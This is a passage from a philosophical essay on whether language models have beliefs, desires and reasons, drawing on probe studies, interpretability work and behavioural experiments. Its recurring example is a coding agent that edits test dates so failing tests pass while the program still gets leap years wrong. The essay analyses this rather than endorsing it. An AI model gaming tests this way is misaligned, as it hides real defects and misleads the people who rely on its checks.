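To find such a state, researchers usually train a probe, a second and much simpler program that reads some feature from a model's activations. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, explain how this works for truth. Researchers give the model the sentence "China is bigger than the Vatican", record the activations in one layer and label them "true". They do the same with "Russia is smaller than Hungary" and label those activations "false". The probe never receives the sentences themselves. In the simplest kind of probe, training finds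 weights w and a constant b for the formula

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

where the x's are the activations. A positive score means "true" and a negative score means "false". If we think of the activations as a point in a space with n dimensions, the weights pick out a direction in that space, and the probe measures how far along it the point lies. Researchers then test the probe on new sentences. If it does well, the activations carry information about which sentences are true, or at least about something that goes along with truth.

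Some early probes detected only something that correlates with truth. One group trained its probe on affirmative statements, and Levinstein and Herrmann then tested popular probes of this kind on negated ones. Millière and Buckner report that the probes did worse than chance on negations of the statements they had been trained on. The probes may have been detecting something like whether a sentence was a simple, positive statement of the sort found on Wikipedia.

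It may seem strange that a probe could do worse than guessing. Later work by Bürger and colleagues, which Friedman and Duede discuss, suggests how this can happen. Bürger and colleagues found two directions related to truth, one that works for sentences in general and one that depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. To simplify, let t be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The first direction carries t and the second carries t × p. In affirmative sentences these are always equal, so a probe trained only on affirmative sentences can't tell them apart. Suppose it happens to learn the score

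t + 2(t × p).

The probe gives 3 to every true affirmative sentence and −3 to every false one, so it classifies them all correctly. But it gets every negated sentence wrong. "Paris is not in Spain" is true but scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the probe labels it false. "Paris is not in France" is false but scores −1 + 2 = 1, so the probe labels it true.

Researchers can fix this particular problem by including negated sentences in the training data. Marks and Tegmark found that sufficiently large models separate true from false statements along a clear direction in their activations, and that changing those activations can make a model treat a true statement as false. However, Friedman and Duede point out that a probe might instead be detecting what experts widely believe, or what sounds reasonable. Researchers can rule out these alternatives only by testing sentences where expert belief or plausibility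 differs from the truth, and they have no complete list of alternatives, just as the programmer had no complete list of goals to test.

### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

A probe can also find information that the model never uses. Goldstein and Levinstein use Othello-GPT to explain this problem. Researchers trained this small model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. From the model's activations, probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. But perhaps the activations stored only the list of moves, and the probes had learned to compute the board from it.

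To test this, the researchers changed the activations to represent a different board. The model then predicted moves that were legal on that board, so it was using the representation. Millière and Buckner describe how researchers could use similar interventions to identify a mistake. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If a probe shows that the model represented the subject as plural, and changing that representation to singular makes it write the correct verb, it probably made the error because it misrepresented the subject. The programmer would like to run the same test on the coding agent. If the agent edited the dates because it wrongly represented the tests as mistaken, correcting that representation should stop the edit.

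Interventions can be misleading if they are too strong. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a feature of Claude 3 Sonnet, meaning a direction in its activations that stands for something, which responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When researchers forced this feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature can affect what the model writes, but it is weaker evidence about what the feature does in ordinary conversations, where it never reaches such values.

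### Choosing a rhyme in advance

To explain an action, we usually need to know what the agent was trying to do as well as what it believed. Some of the best evidence that a model has such states comes from studying how it writes poetry. In work from 2025 that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues used a method called circuit tracing to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced parts of the model with simpler components, trained to give the same outputs with far fewer active features, and then traced which features affected which. The results are reliable only to the extent that the simplified model works like the original.

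Researchers found that the model plans its rhymes. After it writes a line ending in "mat", for example, features for possible rhymes such as "hat" and "cat" become active before it begins the next line. The model then writes a line that leads up to one of them. Because it produces only one token at a time, one might have expected it to look for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

The philosopher Iwan Williams has asked whether states like these are intentions. He also considers function vectors, which *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* describes as compact representations of a task. If a prompt gives the pairs "hot, cold" and "tall, short" and then the word "big", a model will usually answer "small". A few of its attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between tokens, carry a vector that represents the task of giving opposites. If researchers add this vector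 while the model processes a different text, the model will tend to give opposites there too.

According to Friedman and Duede, Williams thinks both kinds of state plausibly meet three of his five conditions. They have the function of bringing about what they represent. They can concern something that comes later, at least ten tokens ahead. And they can represent an aim abstractly enough to allow more than one way of achieving it. But ten tokens is about a line of verse, and a coding agent may have to keep to a goal through hundreds of commands.

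Williams is more doubtful about the other two conditions, commitment and planning. Someone who has settled on an intention normally stops considering the alternatives and fits her other intentions around it. But when the model has settled on "hat", the feature for "cat" still affects how the model writes the line, and the model's intention-like states only partly constrain one another. In his summary on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, Williams calls the result mixed. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a plan B in mind and often carry out plan A in a way that leaves plan B open. This is a good point, but it makes the poetry result harder to interpret, because the influence of "cat" could indicate either sensible planning or a failure to commit.

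Function vectors may also be unstable across question formats. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson 2026) reports that vectors extracted for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice questions were nearly at right angles, so they had almost nothing in common. It also reports other vectors that were more stable across formats. A person's intention to give the opposite of a word presumably doesn't depend on whether she is filling in a blank or ticking a box. The finding suggests that function vectors would do badly on something like Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity condition. It doesn't refute Williams's claim about abstraction, since a vector that works in only one format could still allow several ways of achieving its aim.

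### Representations and dispositions to act

Goldstein and Levinstein divide the question of whether a model has beliefs and desires into two parts. The first is whether it has internal representations of the world, and they think the evidence that it does is quite strong. They examine several theories of representation. Depending on the theory, an internal state must carry information, affect behaviour, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, share the structure of what it represents, or result from a process of selection. They argue that language models meet all these requirements.

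The second part is whether models have stable enough dispositions to act, and they think the evidence for this is inconclusive. Coding agents divide a large task into smaller ones, write and test code, and try something else when a plan fails. It is natural to describe this behavior in terms of beliefs and goals. But users give these agents their goals, each session starts without memories of the last, and training may have produced a patchwork of competing tendencies instead of a coherent set of desires. The first objection seems the weakest, because a soldier who is given orders can still reason.

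Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious problem is that a small change in the wording of a prompt can greatly change what a model does. They suggest two replies. Maybe each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Or maybe the model always has the same goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things because it doesn't always say what it believes. The second reply could explain away almost any inconsistency, so it needs independent support. A probe could provide some if it found a representation that stayed the same while the model's answers changed.

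They conclude that the question is easier for representationalists than for interpretationists, because we have perfect access to what happens inside a model. But we have perfect access only to the numbers, and the trouble with truth probes shows how hard it can be to tell what those numbers represent.

### Several mechanisms at once

Even a representation that meets every condition may be only part of the explanation. Beckmann and Queloz argue that models combine sophisticated mechanisms with crude ones, such as memorised passages and shallow rules of thumb, and that the two kinds often work in parallel. They see this as an important difference from human thought. For example, Millière and Buckner cite research suggesting that Othello-GPT's representation of the board comes from many separate and sometimes conflicting rules, not from a single consistent procedure.

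The same might be true of the coding agent. One mechanism may have computed that changing the dates would make the tests pass, while another made edits to test files more likely after repeated failures. If either was enough to produce the edit, the agent would still make it when researchers switched off only the first, and they might conclude that the first had played no part. They would have to switch off each mechanism separately and then both together. People can act from mixed motives too, as the woman who gave to the hospital might have done, but both of her motives are considerations that we can think through. We can't re-enact a tendency to edit test files after repeated failures, because it isn't a consideration.

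### Believing and merely accepting

Friedman and Duede think that probes face a deeper problem. Following the philosopher Michael Bratman, they take accepting something to mean treating it as a good enough basis for action, whether or not one believes it. For example, a barrister may accept during a trial that her client is innocent. What she accepts affects what she does and has to fit reasonably well with the other things she accepts, so a state of acceptance could meet many of the conditions for belief.

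We normally tell belief from acceptance by seeing what changes them. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, whereas what someone accepts also depends on what is at stake. The programmer could keep the evidence about leap years the same but tell the agent in one session that the program is a classroom exercise and in another that real customers depend on it. If the agent treated the tests as wrong only in the classroom exercise, it probably accepted that they were wrong without believing it. The programmer could also tell the agent that someone had checked the dates against a calendar. A belief should respond to that evidence, while something the agent had accepted for convenience might not.

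Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should begin by studying how models behave across many different conversations, varying the instructions, the tools available and what the model can see of earlier exchanges. They compare this to research on weakly electric fish, which change their electric fields to avoid interfering with each other. Researchers had studied the fish with signals that covered the whole body. They did not realise that prey produces much narrower signals until they watched the fish hunt. When they tested the fish with narrower signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

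This is a strong objection to training a probe on a narrow set of sentences and calling the result a belief. It is less clearly an objection to probes in general, because researchers can also run a probe in all of these contexts. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* proposes such a test for preferences. If a model prefers mathematics, a probe that seems to detect which tasks it prefers might instead be detecting that a task involves mathematics. The test is to change the context so that the model's preferences change, and see whether the probe's readings change with them.

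Friedman and Duede also suggest that we could answer many practical questions about models from their behaviour, without deciding whether they have beliefs. That may be enough for someone who only wants to know when to trust a model. But it doesn't answer Block, because his machine could give the same answers as someone who believed the tests were wrong, however much we varied the conversation.

### Why this is still a view from outside

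Suppose researchers find a state in the coding agent that represents the tests as having to pass, show that it is not just a matter of acceptance, and prevent the edit by suppressing that state. They would then have evidence that the agent made the edit because of this consideration and not because it believed the tests were wrong. Re-enactment alone could not provide this evidence, which is the kind that Davidson's objection to Collingwood requires.

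In Collingwood's sense, though, the researchers would still be looking at the outside of the event. They would know that one pattern of activations led to another, which led to the edit. Training could have connected the first pattern to something irrelevant, such as writing a line of poetry, and a diagram of the circuit would show the same kind of arrow. The researchers have to think about tests and dates for themselves to see why wanting the tests to pass is a reason to change the dates but not to write poetry.

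Researchers also have to think about the subject matter to say what the patterns represent. Someone had to know some geography to label the sentences about China and Hungary as true or false. In the Othello research, Friedman and Duede note, describing the squares as "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white" led to very different results, and a researcher needs some understanding of the game to think of trying this. This supports Heal's view that we understand thoughts by thinking about their subject matter, although it doesn't show that the model thinks about it in the same way.

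Collingwood's historian could still use a probe. Its output needs interpreting, just as an edict is only marks on a page until someone works out what the emperor was trying to achieve, but either can show that an attractive interpretation is wrong. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a newer tool, the activation oracle, whose output is closer to a document. It is a language model that researchers train to take activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. If the oracle's answer was that the agent was treating the tests as mistaken, the programmer could immediately see how that would favour changing them. She would then need to check whether the answer was true, for example by altering the activations it described and seeing whether the agent still made the edit.

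## The view that there are no reasons to understand

A researcher who looks inside a network for the coding agent's reason assumes that there might be one, but sceptics think there isn't. They think a programmer who works out why changing the dates would have seemed sensible has not understood the agent, because nobody was thinking those thoughts. Currie's *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT* (2026) defends a version of this view. She uses "empathize" broadly, to include taking up someone's beliefs and values as well as sharing their feelings, so much of her argument applies to re-enactment too.

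### Currie's three arguments

Currie considers three standard accounts of empathy and argues that we can't empathise with ChatGPT on any of them.

On the first account, to empathise with someone is to feel something like what they feel, or at least to make sense of it. Currie says that ChatGPT has no emotions, so there are none for us to share or make sense of.

Currie takes her second account, which centres on values, from the philosopher L. A. Paul. She imagines Sarah, an environmental activist in California who is deciding whether to leave home to study law. We can know that Sarah values justice and community without knowing how the choice looks to her. To understand that, we have to see why she cares about this particular beach and these neighbours. Currie thinks we can't understand ChatGPT in this way, because it doesn't value anything in particular.

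The third account centres on beliefs. Currie says that ChatGPT has none, because it doesn't evaluate the sentences it produces as true or false. Her overall argument is roughly this:

1. To empathise with something, we have to take up its point of view.
2. A point of view is made up of emotions, values or beliefs, which fit together and change in response to the world.
3. ChatGPT has no emotions, values or beliefs.
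4. So ChatGPT has no point of view, and we can't empathise with it.

The first two premises are about empathy, and someone could accept them without knowing anything about language models. The third is a factual claim about one family of models. The part about emotions matters least for re-enactment, since Collingwood thought historians could rethink Caesar's thoughts without feeling what he felt. The parts about values and beliefs matter more, because a train of thought that leads to an action needs a goal and some belief about how to achieve it.

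### Testing the claims about ChatGPT

Currie says that ChatGPT has no aims beyond the queries people type in. But she says it would have values of its own if it could combine different senses and make evaluative judgements, or could query the world by itself in pursuit of a goal. Models have since moved in this direction. Shevlin (2026) points out in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* that they now analyse images and video, search the web and use other software. A coding agent queries its environment whenever it runs a test and reads the error message.

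Currie could reply that the agent doesn't do this by itself, because the programmer set the task. A better reply is that an agent willing to pursue any goal it receives doesn't care about any of them in the way Sarah cares about her beach. That seems right, but an agent can act for a reason without caring about the goal in that way, as the earlier example of a soldier carrying out an order shows.

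Her claims about belief are easier to test. Currie argues that a believer uses what it learns in other contexts. If we heard that Linda was campaigning for women's rights on Mars, where women report unfair treatment, we would start to wonder what she had to put up with at work. Currie says that ChatGPT's dispositions don't change like this, because nobody can update its background beliefs without retraining it. A conversation normally leaves a model's weights unchanged, but the model processes the earlier conversation again before each reply, so what a user says at the start can affect everything that follows.

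Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, describes asking ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac was married. It answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine, and then denied that Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day. When Frankish said that Balzac was Sally's favourite author and asked where she should go to see the town where her favourite author married, it again answered Berdychiv, combining a fact from training with something Frankish had only just said. The model therefore did more than repeat a sentence, although it was not perfectly reliable, and in another trial it said he married in Paris. As Shevlin notes, what a model picks up in a conversation usually disappears when the conversation ends, which is a difference in how long its beliefs last.

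Currie also says that a model only associates words that tend to occur together and doesn't represent the world they describe. Experiments on Othello-GPT count against this for at least one small model, because changing the model's representation of the board changed its moves.

She also cites a study by Strachan and colleagues in which GPT models often failed to recognise a faux pas. She concludes that the models can't judge which explanation of a rude remark is more likely. But when Strachan and colleagues asked GPT-4 which explanation was more likely, it did well. They concluded that it could make the inference but had been reluctant to commit itself.

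Finally, Currie quotes ChatGPT's statement that it has no personal preferences, though she recognises that its developers may have trained it to say so. Models' statements about themselves are poor evidence either way. For example, when Anthropic had a Claude model run a vending machine business in its offices, the model said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, although it had no body.

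Currie's third premise therefore looks doubtful for beliefs. It is more plausible for values of Sarah's kind, and more plausible still for emotions.

### A shared form of life

The psychiatrist and philosopher Thomas Fuchs argues that understanding another presupposes a shared form of life, an objection that doesn't depend on how well models perform. People who read about a late delivery know what it is like to wait at home for a parcel, to need what is in it and to have promised it to somebody else. A model can write about these experiences but has never had them. However, Dilthey's common life included language, law and manners, and a model's training text contains a great deal of those.

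Shevlin imagines us meeting aliens who have industry, art and complicated social relationships, but nothing like our emotions, hunger or pain. We would need new concepts for much of their mental life. But it's hard to see how we could interpret what they did, or even recognise them as intelligent, without ascribing some beliefs, desires and intentions to them. A very different form of life might therefore limit our understanding of the aliens' reasons without ruling it out.

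Someone who agrees with Fuchs could reply that the aliens still have lives. Things can go well or badly for them, and they depend on one another. Nothing obviously goes badly for the coding agent if the tests fail. The example shows that an agent can have reasons without having a life like ours, but not that it can have them with nothing at stake.

### Playing a game or playing a character

Frankish thinks a model with nothing at stake can have only one kind of reason. He gives models the benefit of the doubt by adopting Dennett's intentional stance, and so credits ChatGPT with millions of beliefs, including the one about Berdychiv. He finds it harder to credit it with desires, because a language model doesn't need to feed itself, reproduce or get along with anyone, and it is unclear what it would gain by informing us of something.

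Frankish compares the model to a chess computer, which has no needs either. The simplest desire that makes sense of the computer's moves is a desire to play chess. Similarly, he says, a language model wants only to play "the chat game". The player receives text from an unknown source and has to answer in a way that would be cooperative in a human conversation, by being informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Users can change the rules, for example by asking for a story or a poem. In his view, models do nothing else with words, so they never assert, advise or warn. Frankish calls them "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have plenty of beliefs but hardly any desires.

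On this account, ChatGPT did have a reason for saying that Balzac married in Berdychiv. It believed that he did and that saying so was a good move. But its reasons aren't the ones its words suggest. If a model tells a man with chest pains to see a doctor, he may think it is worried about his heart. He would then have re-enacted the wrong thought, because the model was only making an appropriate move.

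Frankish asks why we shouldn't say that people are playing the chat game too. He answers that what people say is part of a much larger pattern of things they do, and we need a wider range of desires to explain it. This makes his account harder to apply to coding agents, which also change files and run programs. A cooperative agent would have told the programmer that the program still got leap years wrong. To predict that the agent would change the dates instead, we have to ascribe a desire to pass the tests. Frankish allows for desires that serve the game, and he could say this is one of them. But we would then be relying mostly on the desire to pass the tests to predict what the agent does, and on his account that is what justifies ascribing a desire.

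Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that we think of a chatbot as playing a role. We can then talk about what the character believes and wants, as we do with characters in a novel, without claiming that the machine believes or wants anything. They offered this as a useful way to think and were careful not to say what, if anything, lies behind the role. This approach works well for the blue blazer, which belongs only to the character of a shopkeeper.

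Shevlin considers a stronger view, which he calls "mere roleplay", on which models have no mental states at all. He thinks this view doesn't explain why a model's character behaves so consistently. When an improvising actor plays a man in a rage, the rage is imaginary, but the actor's real intention to portray it explains the shouting. If models have no mental states, no such intention can explain how their characters behave.

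Perhaps a model combines fragments of human writing much as players combine their contributions in exquisite corpse, a game the Surrealists played in the 1920s. Each player adds to a story or drawing after seeing only a fragment of what came before, and the result usually makes some sense, although none of the players planned it. Shevlin thinks this comparison suits models without post-training, which drift from one voice to another, but not current assistants, which keep to one persona while taking in new information and cooperating with other agents.

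The steady persona is weaker evidence than he suggests, because post-training could have made one style of text much more probable than the rest. The use of new information is stronger evidence, since something has to keep track of it. But it supports the claim that models have something like beliefs more than the claim that they intend to play a part.

### Reasons that nobody has

In Shakespeare's play, Hamlet finds his uncle Claudius, who murdered his father, praying. Hamlet is about to kill him but decides to wait, because he believes that a man who dies praying goes to heaven, and sending Claudius to heaven would be no revenge. Anyone can follow this reasoning and see why waiting seemed right. But Hamlet never existed, so nobody waited for that reason. We can therefore successfully re-enact a train of thought even if nobody acted on it, and the same could be true of the coding agent.

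This is a serious problem for anyone who infers that a model is thinking because its reasoning is easy to follow. It is less serious for Collingwood, who had plenty of other evidence that Caesar existed and could think.

The example is also a problem for Currie's view. She accepts that we can imagine the goals of a character in a novel from the traits the author gave the character and what we know about the novel's world. But if imaginable goals are enough for us to empathise with a character, ChatGPT's lack of real goals can't stop us from empathising with it. Its persona has goals that we can imagine, and its developers chose many of its traits. It seems more accurate to say that we can take up the persona's point of view, but that doing so doesn't show that anyone has it.

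Being able to rethink a piece of reasoning doesn't show that someone thought it first, though a defender of re-enactment might suggest that it does, since Shakespeare thought Hamlet's thought. A few sentences drawn from a hat could happen to form a valid argument, and we could still follow it. Re-enacting an argument shows us how its steps support each other, but it doesn't show us where they came from.

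The comparison with fiction fails in one important respect. Hamlet's reasoning explains events only within the play, and Claudius survives the scene because Shakespeare wrote it that way. But the agent's test file really did change, and no imaginary thought could have changed it. A sceptic therefore needs another explanation of the edit. The network may have computed what an assistant with those instructions would probably do next. The programmer's re-enactment might then predict the edit very well, even though nobody had deliberated about it.

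Schmetkamp (2020), in *Understanding A.I.*, uses fiction to defend taking the perspective of humanoid robots. She agrees that robots don't feel anything and have no beliefs in a rich sense. But we can follow how a film character sees the world even though the character doesn't exist, and she thinks it makes no difference whether a perspective is narrated, projected or programmed. She notes that the comparison is imperfect, because a film character has a detailed inner life, which the film condenses, while a robot has no such story. A robot can also respond to us, unlike a film character, who can't object to anything we think about them. For example, a care robot can insist when a patient refuses to take her medicine.

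Schmetkamp and Currie mostly agree about what machines lack but disagree about what empathy requires. Schmetkamp requires only that we ascribe a perspective to the robot, while Currie requires that the robot really has one. Currie's standard is better for someone who wants to know why a machine did something. Misreading a character in a film does no harm, but a programmer who ascribes the wrong perspective to an agent will try to fix the wrong problem. However, Schmetkamp also says that robots perceive, classify and evaluate their surroundings and act on what they register. This is a claim about the robots themselves, and if it is true, their perspective isn't wholly fictional.

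### Whose reasons they are

Even if the train of thought about the delivery dates helps explain the edit, it could belong to the people who wrote the training text, to the persona, or to the model.

The writers had reasons. Some were programmers, and a few had probably changed a test to get a program accepted before a deadline. But those were reasons for their own edits, since none of them had seen this program or received this instruction. Currie suggests that ChatGPT at best reproduces the beliefs of most people or of some group. This is plausible when someone asks it whether love is a good value, but less plausible for a new mistake about leap years, because nobody had an opinion on that mistake for the model to reproduce.

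When we re-enact an agent's reasoning, we normally find the persona's reasons, because the agent writes in the persona's voice. For instance, the persona's reason for changing the dates was that the tests had to pass. If the persona is only a role, it has this reason in the same sense that Hamlet has his.

If the model is like an actor, its own reason is about the performance, perhaps that such an assistant would do this next. An actor who plays a jewel thief doesn't want the jewels. Frankish points out that "the model" could mean the abstract design, a copy running on a particular server, or the brief activity during a single chat. He sets aside the abstract design because abstract things don't cause anything. He assumes we mean the running copy, though he sees a case for the single chat.

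The programmer could get some evidence by giving the agent the same task under different personas. If the agent stops editing the dates when she tells it to act as a cautious reviewer, the edit probably depended on the persona. If it edits the dates in every role and only describes the edit differently, the explanation is probably something all the roles share.

### Whether debunking arguments rule out beliefs and desires

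Sceptics can explain why models seem to have reasons even if they don't. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* proposes the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind in fluent text, as people see faces in clouds. Cappelen and Dever argued that the impression of talking to someone soon wears off with ELIZA, a simple chatbot from 1966, but not with current models. The same review replies that better conversation might only strengthen the illusion. This is a good reason to distrust the impression, but the impression can't settle the question, because people would have it whether or not models had beliefs. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine two arguments that try to settle it.

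The first argument is that models fail when someone slightly changes a task, so they never had the ability they seemed to have. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave the same answer even when the riddle said the mother had died.

Grzankowski and colleagues compare this with a human mistake. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. Nobody concludes that these people can't reason. Other failures may have more to do with how a model receives its input. For example, models have struggled to count the r's in "strawberry", but they receive the word in chunks rather than letter by letter. These replies work for isolated mistakes, but Grzankowski and colleagues accept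 that a bad enough pattern of errors would be strong evidence against an ability.

The second argument is that we don't need to mention beliefs if the model's mechanism (multiplying matrices) or its training history (learning to predict the next token) fully explains what it writes. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this works only if the two explanations compete and the one without beliefs is better. Explaining someone's behaviour by her neurons doesn't normally compete with explaining it by what she believes. And a model that has to predict the word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" has a logic problem to solve, so it may have learned to reason in order to predict. They add that "it multiplied matrices" would explain any output, so it doesn't help us predict one answer over another, whereas ascribing a belief often does.

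They do allow that training history can sometimes undermine a claim about a model's mind. The training text is full of people describing their experiences, so we would expect a model to produce such descriptions even if it had no experiences. We would also expect it to give reasons for its actions even if it had none, so we can more safely ascribe beliefs and desires to it from what it does in different situations.

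Some sceptics say instead that a model's history makes understanding impossible. Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that the text a model produces can't express an intention to communicate, because its training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that post-training rewards replies that people prefer, so a model may well have learned to represent what people want. They also question whether anyone knows enough about the mind to say which kinds of history understanding requires.

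They conclude that we may ascribe beliefs and desires to models in an undemanding sense, but they are much more cautious about consciousness. In this sense, a belief could just be an internal state of the kind that representationalists look for. They admit that this may not be the right account of human belief, so one could object that models have "beliefs" only because the word now means less. They answer that such a state would still be a genuine mental state, though simpler than ours.

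This is a good reply to someone who thinks the mechanism or the training settles the question. But Keshet, who denies that reasons guide a model's outputs, could accept all of it. A state in the model might represent that the tests must pass, and make the edit more likely, without the model regarding anything as a reason for the edit.

### Three frameworks

Shevlin, who also co-wrote *Deflating Deflationism*, sorts views about AI minds by two questions: whether models have mental states, and whether it is appropriate to talk as if they do. On the "mindless machines" view, the answer to both is no. On the "mere roleplay" view, models have no mental states, but it is useful to talk as if they did. On the "minimal cognitive agents" view, models have some simple beliefs, desires and intentions, so it can be appropriate to ascribe these to them. Currie's position belongs with the first view. Frankish's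 is closest to the last, though the agent he describes has only one basic desire.

Shevlin finds the last view the most promising, partly because some mental concepts have stricter requirements than others. Some people who report having no mental imagery can still work out how an object would look if it were rotated. We say that they do this without imagery, not that they have an unusual kind of it, which suggests that imagery has to involve a particular kind of process. Belief seems to require less. If a friend avoids meat and campaigns against factory farming, we can say, without knowing anything about her brain, that she believes eating meat is wrong. It would therefore be reasonable to take a model's apparent beliefs more seriously than its apparent feelings.

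One objection is that a chess computer would then have beliefs too. Shevlin replies that its belief-like states are only about chess, while a language model's cover almost everything people write about and can combine to guide what it does. He also suggests that belief is a matter of degree, and can be stronger in some respects than in others. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but they don't fit this into the rest of what they think. Some philosophers place the delusion halfway between believing and imagining. Similarly, the coding agent might treat the expected dates as mistaken when it edits the tests, but leave the same dates in the user manual. It would then be hard to answer yes or no when asked whether the agent believed the dates were wrong, but the programmer could still find out which of its actions fitted that belief.

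## Which method predicts language models better

The programmer wants to know what the coding agent will do next time, whether or not it believed anything about the dates. She could put herself in its place, ascribe goals and beliefs to it, or rely on statistics about what such models have done before. If putting herself in its place often misleads her where the other methods succeed, then a train of thought making sense to her is poor evidence that the agent followed it. This would undermine re-enactment as evidence about models, but not as an account of what statements about reasons mean.

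### Projecting from the human case

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people judge what a model can do. Each respondent estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, then saw how it had answered another and could revise the estimate. Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from 79 tasks ranging from law and economics to logic puzzles.

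People naturally judge each other this way. Someone who can solve a problem in economics can almost certainly do simple arithmetic, so respondents who saw a correct answer in economics became more confident of a correct answer in arithmetic. But Llama-2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, got the arithmetic question wrong after answering the economics question correctly. It also correctly tracked which players had swapped positions in a football match, then failed on an almost identical puzzle.

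To score people's expectations, Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model on the survey answers and used it to estimate what people would expect of eight real models. Let b be the probability that people give to a correct answer, and let y be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

average of [yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)] / average of [y + α(1 − y)],

where α sets how much wrong answers count. When α is 1, the score is just the average probability that people gave to what actually happened. GPT-4 had the best result, 0.569, but someone who said "50%" every time would have scored 0.5. When α is 99, which suits a person who uses a model only if she is at least 99% sure of it, GPT-4 had the worst result, 0.379. At that setting almost nothing matters except the wrong answers, so the figure means that people gave GPT-4 a little over a 60% chance of being right on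 questions it got wrong. The other seven models did hardly any better, with scores of up to 0.392.

These results are now mostly of historical interest, because the models are old, people have had a lot of practice with newer ones, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the survey. The mismatch may well persist, though. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that a model's activations before it starts to answer carry information about how likely it is to succeed, and that what is difficult for a model by this measure differs systematically from what people judge difficult. Asking the models doesn't solve the problem either, since every model tested in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) was overconfident about which coding tasks it could do.

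But the respondents only predicted whether answers would be correct. Nobody asked them to re-enact a model's decision by thinking through its situation and deciding what to do. The survey is good evidence against assuming that abilities go together in models as they do in people. A programmer who puts herself in the agent's place can easily make that assumption without noticing, but she can also learn to stop making it.

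### Ascribing goals and beliefs

Someone who takes the intentional stance expects a model to do whatever would best serve its goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) tests how closely models meet this expectation. In one task, a model has to choose two blocks from a set of three to five and build the tallest possible tower. It can measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement is typically off by 10% of the block's height. Averaging four measurements of a block would halve the error, so someone taking the intentional stance would expect a model with this goal to measure each block several times.

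Everitt and colleagues ran eight models 30 times on each task at each number of blocks. They scored each model's performance against what it could have achieved by fully using the abilities it had shown on separate parts of the task, with 1 meaning full use and 0 meaning random action. Most models scored below 1. All of them took fewer measurements when they needed the blocks' heights for a larger task than when measuring was the whole task, and most then built worse towers than they could have. Anyone who assumed that these models would do their best to reach the goal in their instructions would therefore have made wrong predictions.

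Ranked by how fully they used their abilities, the models came out in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, so an observer who had seen the ranking on one task could have made a good guess about another. Everitt and colleagues don't report how accurately this method would predict a model's individual choices, and they say a much larger study would be needed to establish that the measure has predictive power. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that an agent coped well with changes that left the task equally difficult, but could be influenced by irrelevant features of the environment that looked like goals.

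The best evidence for ascribing mental states concerns beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models 500 cases in each of three tasks: judging whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. For each case, they asked three questions about how likely something was and thirteen that required a decision, such as whether to accept a bet.

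Suppose a model thinks there is a 20% chance that a patient has kidney disease. A bet that wins 2 points if the patient has it and loses 1 point otherwise is worth 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4 points on average, so the model should decline. If the bet wins 9 points, it is worth 1 point on average, and the model should accept. In general, a bet that wins r points is worth taking if the probability is above 1/(r + 1), which is a third for the first bet and a tenth for the second. Smolin and Wilder don't assume that models follow this rule exactly. Their formula, rewritten in terms of odds, is

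odds of accepting = k × (odds of the belief / odds at the threshold)^β,

where k and β are constants that they estimate from the model's other choices. If k is 1 and β is 2, this model would accept the first bet 20% of the time and the second about 84% of the time.

Smolin and Wilder inferred the belief from a model's answers to some questions and used it to predict the rest. They measured how often the predictions put two cases in the right order, where guessing would give 0.5. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95. They remained accurate when Smolin and Wilder estimated the constants from two of the areas and applied them to the third, or estimated them from some ways of presenting the decision and applied them to others. Weaker models were much less predictable. For example, they often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent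 decision that was worded differently.

This is what an interpretationist would hope to find, and it makes it harder to say that capable models have no stable views from one question to the next. But Smolin and Wilder didn't test whether a predictor that didn't use beliefs would have done as well. They also found that the belief depended partly on the conversation. When they had two of the models reason about the same case several times, about half of the variation in the probabilities a model gave depended on which piece of reasoning it had just written. So the programmer may need to know what the agent has written in this session, as well as which model it is.

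### Predicting from the question

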